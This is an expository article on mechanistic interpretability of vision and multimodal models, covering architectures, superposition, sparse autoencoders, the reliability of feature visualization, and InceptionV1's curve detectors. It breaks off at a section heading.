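# Mechanistic interpretability of vision and multimodal models

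## The models and the basic ideas

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its weights and the numbers it computes with them between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with behavioural study, which compares only the network's inputs and outputs. Most current work concerns language models, but much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus inspected the filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that those in the first layers responded to edges and those in later layers to more complex patterns. In 2020 a group at OpenAI began the Circuits project, an attempt to explain a whole classifier neuron by neuron.

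Four designs recur in the research on images: the convolutional network, the vision transformer, CLIP's paired encoders, and the vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a language model.

### Convolutional networks

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The Circuits work mainly studied InceptionV1, a classifier that *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. Its 22 layers of weights turn a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet recognition competition.

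Most of those layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input grid. At every position it multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights (a filter), adds up the products together with a constant, and records the total. The grid of totals from one filter is a channel. For channel k at position p,

yₖ(p) = ReLU( bₖ + Σ w · x ),

where the sum runs over every input channel and every place in the window. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Without some such bend between them, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

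As the image passes through InceptionV1, the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows, from 112 × 112 positions and 64 channels after the first layer to 7 × 7 positions and 1,024 channels near the end. The early layer mixed3b, which researchers have studied closely, has 28 × 28 positions and 480 channels, or 376,320 numbers for one photograph. All 784 numbers in a channel come from the same weights, so researchers count a channel as a single neuron, or unit. By that count, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits articles. That is a lot, but a determined group of people could study them all.

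The receptive field of a unit is the part of the photograph that can affect its value at one position. In the first layer it is 7 × 7 pixels, the size of the filter. Each later layer takes its input from windows of the previous layer's output, so the field grows with depth. It is at most 91 × 91 pixels in mixed3b, calculated from the filter and step sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list. That is large enough for a curve or a patch of fur but usually too small for a whole dog.

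The weights that connect a channel in one layer to a channel in the next form a small grid, at most 5 × 5 in the main part of the network. A person can view this grid as a picture.

### Vision transformers

Convolution has locality built in, since each unit depends only on its neighbourhood. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, gave up most of this built-in locality and applied the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to images. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches with sides of P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. With a 224 × 224 image and 16-pixel patches, N is 196, and each patch holds 768 numbers. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector of fixed width, the image token. The model puts an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence, adds a learned position vector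 to every token, and feeds the class token's final state to the classifier. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the data.

The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector for each token, and a key and a value vector for each token too. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, and each token receives the weighted average of all the values. The MLP works on one token at a time, with two matrices and a non-linear function between them. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vectors z:

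z′ = z + Attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Each component adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth equals the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can split a model's output into contributions from individual components.

Single coordinates are also less attractive to study in the residual stream. In a convolutional network, ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives the channels a special status. The hidden layer inside an MLP has the same property. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so coordinate 55 need not be more meaningful than an arbitrary combination of coordinates.

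### CLIP and vision-language models

InceptionV1 can only choose among its 1,000 categories. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts, has no fixed list. It consists of an image encoder (a convolutional network in some versions, a ViT in others) and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector in a common space. The similarity score between image i and text j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, multiplied by a learned scale factor:

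sᵢⱼ = scale × (Iᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Iᵢ| |Tⱼ|).

Training is contrastive. For a batch of N image-text pairs, the model computes all N × N scores. A softmax turns each image's N scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true caption. The same calculation is done for each text across the N images, and the final loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion pairings per batch, nearly all of them wrong. The loss falls as true pairs score higher relative to false ones, but it doesn't require the image and text vectors of a true pair to coincide.

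To classify a photograph, a user embeds the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the one with the highest score. With this method, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train that network. The shared space is also useful for interpretability because it offers a way to compare an image model's internals with words.

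CLIP can score a sentence against a picture but can't write one. A vision-language model (VLM) can. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an influential early example, LLaVA, from a CLIP vision transformer and the language model Vicuna. Between them sits a projector, in this case a single matrix W:

H = W · Z,

where Z holds the encoder's output vectors and H the resulting image tokens, which have the same width as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives the image tokens and the words of the question in one sequence and produces an answer word by word. Liu and colleagues trained the projector alone at first, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The vision encoder stayed fixed throughout. In the later LLaVA-1.5, as *X-LLaVA* (2024)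 sets out, an image becomes 576 tokens, and the projector takes each from 1,024 numbers to 5,120.

Current models keep the same outline but change the details. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. It also adds features from three levels of the vision encoder to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. Because the image enters at several depths, an experiment that alters only the input tokens leaves some of the visual information unchanged. Some developers drop the separate vision encoder altogether, a design that *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) examines.

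Most developers now train the encoder and the language model together, but a good deal is possible without joint training. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) froze a 400-million-parameter vision encoder and a 743-billion-parameter language model and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. The combined system answered 56.8% of questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that come with images. It still scored 42.3% with the images withheld, against 12.2% for random guessing, so a right answer from a VLM is weak evidence that it used the picture.

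### Features, circuits and superposition

The vocabulary for describing what happens inside these models comes largely from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' essay *Zoom In* (2020), which opened the Circuits project. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, a claim known as universality.

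A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues hold that features correspond to directions. At one position, mixed3b produces a list of 480 numbers, h. A direction is another list of 480 numbers, d, and the strength of the feature is the dot product d · h. If d has a one in a single place and zeros everywhere else, the feature is a single unit, and treating units as features was often good enough in InceptionV1. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to play a causal role in the model's behaviour, and they allow it to have a more complicated shape than a straight line in the space of activations.

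A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. Many of the circuits in *Zoom In* have fewer than a dozen features; one builds curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in the previous layer. Such a description is appealing because it can be proved wrong, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In work on transformers, "circuit" often has a coarser meaning, in which the parts are whole attention heads or MLP layers. A circuit of this kind may show where a computation happens without showing what the parts represent.

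Olah and colleagues called the three claims "deliberately speculative". They compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which, on how cells form, was badly wrong. They supported the claims about features and circuits with detailed case studies in InceptionV1. Their evidence for universality was weaker, consisting of a couple of low-level features found in several convolutional networks, and they described it as anecdotal. They also acknowledged that many researchers doubted whether individual neurons meant much.

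The same essay describes the main obstacle to reading a network one unit at a time, which is that some units respond to several unrelated things. Such units are called polysemantic. For example, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 (channel 55 of layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. A unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because both triggers have the same subject. Polysemantic units quickly make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between pairs of meanings.

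Olah and colleagues found a case that suggests why training produces units that respond to unrelated things. A unit in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and proposed that it lets a layer hold more features than it has units, as long as the features seldom occur together.

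Suppose a layer with two units represents three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the layer's activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strength for each feature. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1. This error is called interference, and it is tolerable only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on artificial data with sparse features and observed this kind of arrangement.

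Superposition is still a hypothesis in large networks. According to Barez and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic units (units with several meanings) can arise even when a layer has enough units for each feature to have its own. A polysemantic unit is therefore not proof that the layer had too few units.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in superposition, the natural remedy is to look for the directions and forget about the units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to do this. It rewrites an activation vector x as

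x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions (the dictionary), and the fᵢ(x) are non-negative strengths, nearly all of them zero for any given x. The dictionary has more directions than x has entries, often several times more. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the strengths, where λ sets the penalty for using more features.

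For example, suppose an activation is x = (2.2, 2.6, 2.1), with b = (1, 1, 1) and a dictionary of the four directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Added to b, the first three directions rebuild x exactly at strengths 1.2, 1.6 and 1.1. The fourth direction at strength 2 and the third at strength 1 give (2.2, 2.6, 2.0), which uses two features instead of three and makes only the third number 0.1 too low. The strengths sum to 3.9 in the exact version and 3 in the approximate one, so the approximate version has the lower loss whenever λ exceeds about 0.011. Researchers hope that the fourth direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as fur, that neither of the first two units would have shown alone. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths.

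In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model.

### Correlation and cause

If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, the unit may detect dogs, or it may detect the grass they are standing on. Such evidence is correlational, since it shows only that an activation and a property of the input occur together. The same is true of evidence from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

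Causal evidence comes from changing part of a model and observing the effect. Ablation removes a component, or sets it to zero, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and measures whether the second run's output moves towards the first's.

"Causal" can refer to what makes a unit fire or to what its firing does later in the model. An image optimised to excite a unit shows only what makes it fire. Finding out what the firing does requires an intervention on the unit itself. An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the component was idle, because other components can make up for its absence. Positive results can also mislead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. The direction plainly matters, but the experiment can't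 rule out that the model also represents refusal elsewhere.

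## Feature visualization and the tests of its reliability

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can search a dataset for the photographs that activate it most. Feature visualization instead optimises an image to activate the unit. Most later work follows, or tries to improve on, the method in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017), which includes images for every channel of InceptionV1. They argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's activity from things that merely accompany them. For instance, if a unit responds to a dog's eye alone, the optimised image can contain the eye without the rest of the face.

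### How the optimisation works

The procedure is training turned around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It begins with an image x of random noise. The network computes the activation a(x) of the chosen unit, usually the average of a channel over all its positions. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of a, which tells how much the activation would rise if each pixel value went up slightly. A small step along the gradient produces a new image:

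x ← x + η ∇a(x),

where η sets the size of the step. The cycle then repeats, 2,560 times in the 2017 recipe. To visualize a layer, a class or a direction, only a has to change. For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures from the score before the softmax than from the final probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to push down the scores of the others.

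The method doesn't work in this bare form. The image fills with noise and fine patterns that change sharply from pixel to pixel. These patterns activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The cause isn't fully understood, but it seems to lie partly in the layers that shrink the grid, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

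The most direct remedy is to penalise the fine patterns. The optimiser then looks for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. One common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step does much the same. Both remedies also suppress edges, because an edge is a sharp change too, and many units respond to edges.

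Random transformations suppress noise more selectively. Before each step, the 2017 recipe shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect after a shift, while a recognizable feature such as an eye keeps its effect. Without the transformations, much more of the noise remains.

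The third measure in the 2017 recipe is to optimise an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients give the strength and position of the broad and fine waves that add up to the image. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the broad waves carry most of the energy, so the recipe rescales the coefficients to make a step of a given size change broad shapes more than fine grain. It removes the correlations between colours in a similar way. When the optimiser works on raw pixels, fine patterns take up more of each step and the picture develops more slowly. The change of coordinates doesn't alter the best possible image, but the optimiser may settle on a different local maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also restrain it.

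One problem is left, which is that a single run produces a single image. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, that image looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. To get more variety, the recipe optimises several images together and rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum over positions p of yᵢ(p) · yⱼ(p). This records which channels are active together, a rough summary of texture and style. The objective for a set of images xₘ is then

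maximise Σₘ E[ a(τ(xₘ)) ] − μ Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ cos(Gₘ, Gₙ), with xₘ = F⁻¹(w · zₘ).

Here τ is a random transformation, E the average over these transformations, F⁻¹ the inverse Fourier transform, w the rescaling, zₘ the coefficients that the optimiser changes, and μ the weight on variety. The objective no longer includes the separate penalty R.

Some of the varied images for unit 143 had no eyes, but all of them had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. Without the diversity term, a researcher would probably have called this a dog-head unit. However, the term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, because it rewards differences between images.

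All these measures make the image look more like what a person expects to see. The most extreme methods search only among the outputs of a generative model trained on photographs. Their pictures are the most realistic, but it is hard to know how much comes from the unit and how much from the generator.

### What people learn from the pictures

Whether a visualization explains anything depends partly on what people can do with it. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the rate at which people correctly predict a model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the rate without it. The human studies of feature visualization mostly measure this quantity or something close to it.

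Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated an InceptionV1 channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. They were given reference images for the channel, which were either synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe or natural images from ImageNet. In the first experiment, with 10 participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Without references, it was close to chance (50%). Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones.

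The visualizations helped a lot, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking, with 91% for natural and 72% for synthetic references in the matching condition. Experts did no better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked channels at random or chose ones that looked easy to interpret, which partly answers the suspicion that researchers publish only the best-looking visualizations.

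One objection is that the test favours photographs, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to explain behaviour on natural images. That seems right for most uses, but it leaves the original argument for visualizations untested, because photographs can help people predict responses to other photographs without isolating what causes those responses.

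In the follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a 90 × 90 pixel square. In one copy the square lay where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If visualizations isolate causes, they should outperform other aids on this task, because it requires knowing which part of the photograph matters.

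The study drew on 323 crowd workers and two of its authors, who acted as experts. Crowd workers reached 67% accuracy with synthetic references and between 66% and 67% with natural images, a mixture of both, or natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no references, they reached 60%. By Barez and colleagues' measure, synthetic references therefore improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points, about as much as natural images did. Simple rules did nearly as well; always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible gave 63%. The experts were only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the crowd workers' results.

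The square has a fixed size and may not cover the important detail well, so people may have understood more than the task measured. But this limitation was the same in every condition, and a test designed to detect the claimed advantage of synthetic images did not detect it.

Both studies used InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks are easier to understand, since a larger network has more units to spread its features over and so might have less need for superposition. They studied nine networks, among them ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), vision transformers and CLIP models, and collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 people, using the earlier task with two photographs. With natural references, participants were right about 80% of the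 time for every network. They did no better on any network than on InceptionV1, and slightly worse on the newest designs. Synthetic references were again less helpful than natural ones, though the researchers didn't compare the two for transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to visualize transformer units.

A small change to the task affected accuracy much more than the choice of network did. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew the test photographs for two networks from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Most of what people had learned from the visualizations was therefore about a unit's most extreme responses, while a network processing an ordinary photograph mostly operates well below that level.

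Such experiments are expensive; by the same researchers' estimate, testing every unit in InceptionV1 would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participant with a program. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, q⁺ and q⁻ the two test photographs, and s(q, E) the average visual similarity between a photograph and a set of references, as computed by DreamSim, a model fitted to human judgements of similarity. The estimated probability of a right answer is

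p = σ( α [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to human data. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Across the units of the 2023 study, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The researchers then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and 236 new participants did well on the first group and badly on the second. Across more than 70 million units in 835 models, the score tended to be lower in models that classified images more accurately. But it mostly relied on natural references and on the easy version of the task. In the 2023 study, units that people understood well in the easy version often made little sense to them in the harder one, so a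 high score shows only that a unit's extremes look distinctive. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes related automatic measures, including one for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and one for whether they contain several distinct themes.

### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

People might fail to use even an accurate visualization. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined whether visualizations are accurate at all. They first altered InceptionV1 so that the visualizations of its last layer showed pictures they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the correct class gets the highest score, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In one layer of ResNet-50, they made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly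 identical without changing the network's accuracy. They also cite later work by Bareeva and colleagues on "gradient slingshots", which manipulates visualizations by fine-tuning the network.

These results matter most for audits. A regulator who inspects a network that someone else trained can't rely on its visualizations, since the developer may have had a reason to change them. For an ordinary network, the results prove only that it is possible for a unit's visualization to have nothing to do with its response to photographs.

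Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this happens in unaltered networks. They used class units from the last layer of InceptionV1, because the class each unit should detect is known. A visualization of the "airplane" unit should contain airplane features such as wings. If it does, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of airplanes do.

For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations from the visualization and those from photographs of its class. They then scaled the result so that 1 meant the visualization was as similar to photographs of the class as those photographs were to each other, and 0 meant it was only as similar as photographs of different classes are to each other. The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In the middle of the network, for example, a visualization of a cat was about as similar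 to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The value rose only in the last third.

Some difference is to be expected, since a picture that isolates causes should leave out the sky behind the airplane. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that low-level details may differ. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert located parts of objects in the middle layers, so wings should register there if the visualization contains wings in a form the network treats as wings. Optimised images often seem to reach a high class score through different intermediate processing than photographs do. The check covers only class units and doesn't test visualizations of hidden units, which researchers use to explain circuits.

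Better optimisation might fix this, but there is a limit to what it can guarantee. Suppose the method worked perfectly and delivered the exact inputs at which a unit f reaches its minimum and maximum, together with both values. How well could anyone then predict f(x) for a new image x? Guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that if f is known only to be a neural network, no other way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any f, another network has the same minimum and maximum at the same inputs, but the prediction for that network is off by at least this much. With no more knowledge of f, no method can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

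Even strong assumptions about f help surprisingly little in predicting it from its extremes. Suppose f has a single input between 0 and 1 and never decreases. Both x¹⁰⁰ and x⁰·⁰¹ meet these conditions and run from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. Yet at x = 0.5 the first is practically 0 and the second is about 0.99. The same problem arises for a weighted sum of two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its minimum is always at (0, 0) and its maximum at (1, 1), but f(1, 0) equals w₁, which could be anything between 0 and 1. Of the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues list, only constants and straight lines in one variable can be reliably predicted from their extremes. A known, low limit on how fast f can change makes it possible to tell only whether f(x) is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

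The theorem concerns what feature visualization can guarantee, so it is compatible with the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. Visualizations may be far more reliable for the units of trained networks than in the worst case, and researchers usually look at several of them along with photographs. But visualizations can't establish their own reliability, so researchers need other evidence for it.

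### Forming hypotheses, and images closer to nature

Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always together with other evidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also written that it would never be enough by itself. Their fur unit is a fair example of how to use it, since an idea drawn from the visualizations was then tested against photographs. Work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 also uses visualizations as one kind of evidence among several. Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can be altered to change which photographs activate a unit most, so adding photographs isn't a complete safeguard against a dishonest developer.

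Other researchers have tried to improve the images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, noticed that the 2017 recipe put far too much energy into fine waves when they applied it to a vision transformer. Each wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which fixes where its crests lie. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

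x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}), with r fixed.

The image then has a natural mix of broad and fine detail at every step, and random cropping and added noise are enough to stabilise it.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with 174 participants on a version of the occlusion task, using class units from three networks. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw images from the 2017 recipe. The 2017 images did not significantly improve performance over no visualization. This is the best evidence so far that more natural images can improve understanding, although the study didn't compare MACO with photographs. Fel and colleagues also found that removing the cropping and the noise raised the images' class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but made them less like photographs. They warn that a realistic image may not be faithful to the network. If a network relies on an unnatural fine pattern,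 an accurate image should show it, but MACO's fixed magnitudes may exclude it.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image whose activations match those of reference photographs, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The references for a class unit are random images from the class, and those for a hidden unit are the image patches that activate it most. For each channel in a few chosen layers, VITAL sorts the activations at all positions in the generated image, does the same for the references, and reduces the squared differences between the two sorted lists. An image that repeats the same eye fifty times scores badly because it produces too many high values. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, so that grass doesn't appear in the picture of a beak detector just because birds often stand on grass.

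VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from MACO or the 2017 recipe. When Görgün and colleagues gave CLIP visualizations of ResNet-50's classes, it correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of those from the 2017 recipe. It correctly classified 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's images closer to the class name or the reference photographs than the other methods' images, and their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct class.

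However, most of these measures give higher scores to images that resemble photographs, and resemblance is nearly guaranteed when a method copies the statistics of photographs. In the layer just before the output, VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the clusters formed by photographs of each breed, while images from the 2017 recipe all fell at a single point away from the clusters. This would be strong evidence that the network processes VITAL's images like photographs if the method only maximised activation, but it is weaker because VITAL is optimised to produce activations similar to those of photographs.

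## Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the circuit that builds them

Ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 respond to curves, each at a different angle. The Circuits group expected to understand them in a week but spent months. The group chose curve detectors because they fall between features that nearly everyone accepts, such as the edge detectors in the first layer, and features that many researchers doubt, such as ear or face detectors. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled tests possible, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for a person to trace a unit's connections back to the pixels.

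Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. They respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or when short lines meet the curve at right angles. The cause of the second effect, which the group called combing, is unclear. It may occur because many real curves, such as the rim of a clock or a spoked wheel, have these lines, or it may be a side effect of how the weights build the detector.

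"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, and the group separated four claims:

- Causality: curves make the unit fire, not something that often accompanies curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their radius, brightness, colour or texture.
- Purity: the unit has no other meaningful function.
- Family: the ten units together cover all orientations.

*Zoom In* offers seven arguments, which bear on these claims unequally.

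| Argument | Observation | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimised to excite the units show curves | Causality, purity |
| Dataset examples | Photographs that excite a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle | Purity |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite a unit only near its expected angle; straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly | Causality, generality |
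| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit stops firing and the next one starts | Family |
| Implementation | The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves | Causality, purity |
| Use | Detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer take input from the units | None directly, though it fits all four |
| Handwritten circuit | A network with weights set by hand contains similar units | The explanation of how the units work |

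### One unit across its whole range

The group examined unit 3b:379 over its full range of activations to see how a curve detector behaves below its strongest activations. The unit fires in about 11% of cases. Its average value before ReLU is about −200, so it is usually far from firing.

The photographs with the highest values contain curves like the one in the unit's visualization. Those with weakly positive values contain curves that are too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Those with values near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's angle. This last result is hard to explain if the unit detects something that merely tends to occur with curves, since curves at the wrong angle should then not suppress it more than other images do.

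Still, many of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly show clocks. As a more careful check, one of the researchers labelled more than 800 images without knowing how the unit had responded to them. The images were sampled evenly from bands of activation and sorted into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The four labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top. But many images that activated the unit weakly were labelled unrelated, and how much this matters depends on how one counts.

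When the unit fires, its activation a roughly follows an exponential distribution,

p(a) = (1/s) e^(−a/s),

where s is its average activation when it fires. The share of firings above some level t is e^(−t/s), but those firings supply a larger share of the total activation, (1 + t/s) e^(−t/s). At t = 3s, the two shares are about 5% and 20%. Since the unit fires in only 11% of cases, these strong firings make up about half a percent of all cases. On a plot of probability density they are practically invisible, and the unit seems to spend its time responding weakly to things that aren't curves. Strong firings are so rare that even most of the curves in the dataset appear to fall where the unit fires weakly or not at all, although labelling errors probably account for part of this.

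The group also weighted each activation by its size, plotting a · p(a) instead of p(a). This gives the contribution to the expected value, and by this measure curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the unit's activation. Density is the right measure for checking whether a curve is present whenever the unit fires at all. The contribution to expected value seems better for explaining the rest of the network, because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a weak activation has little effect. But it only approximates an activation's effect on later layers. For example, where the network takes the maximum over neighbouring positions, only the strongest activation counts.

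That leaves 45% from images without a curve label. To see what had excited the unit in these images, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 and used feature visualization to turn the result into a picture. Many of the pictures showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. After hundreds of images he had also begun to see curves as after-images, so errors in this range are likely. But optimising a picture for a set of line and curve detectors tends to produce lines and curves. Some of the 45% is surely labelling error, but it is hard to tell how much.

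### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The group drew curves on a computer, varying their orientation and curvature, and measured the response of 3b:379. The best drawings drove it up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation on photographs, so the neuron can respond strongly to a curve without a clock. Changing the drawing's colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

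Tightly curved arcs excited the unit over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did, because a tighter arc contains more directions, and a full circle contains all of them. A sharp corner excited the unit somewhat when one of its sides lay along the unit's curve, and the strongest response rose with each step as the researchers rounded off the corner. Straight edges at the right angle also produced a partial response, which makes sense if a straight line is treated as a curve with an infinite radius.

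The same drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The group found similar fragility as early as the edge detectors of the second layer. The drawings varied in only these two properties, so an adversary free to change every pixel could presumably change the activation much more. The detectors therefore respond to curves in general, but may not respond to a particular curve.

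To test whether the ten units form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one unit. Each unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its own angle, and as one unit's response faded, its neighbour's grew. However, the units leave two large gaps in orientation and some smaller ones. Units that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve detectors at the missing orientations.

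More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used a method that groups several directions into one block and recovered all orientations as a single connected region. This suggests that the layer represents orientation as one continuous quantity rather than through a list of separate detectors, and that the ten neurons, like Gorton's features, each cover part of it. This interpretation is consistent with the earlier measurements, but it makes the exact number of neurons seem less important.

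### How the weights build a curve

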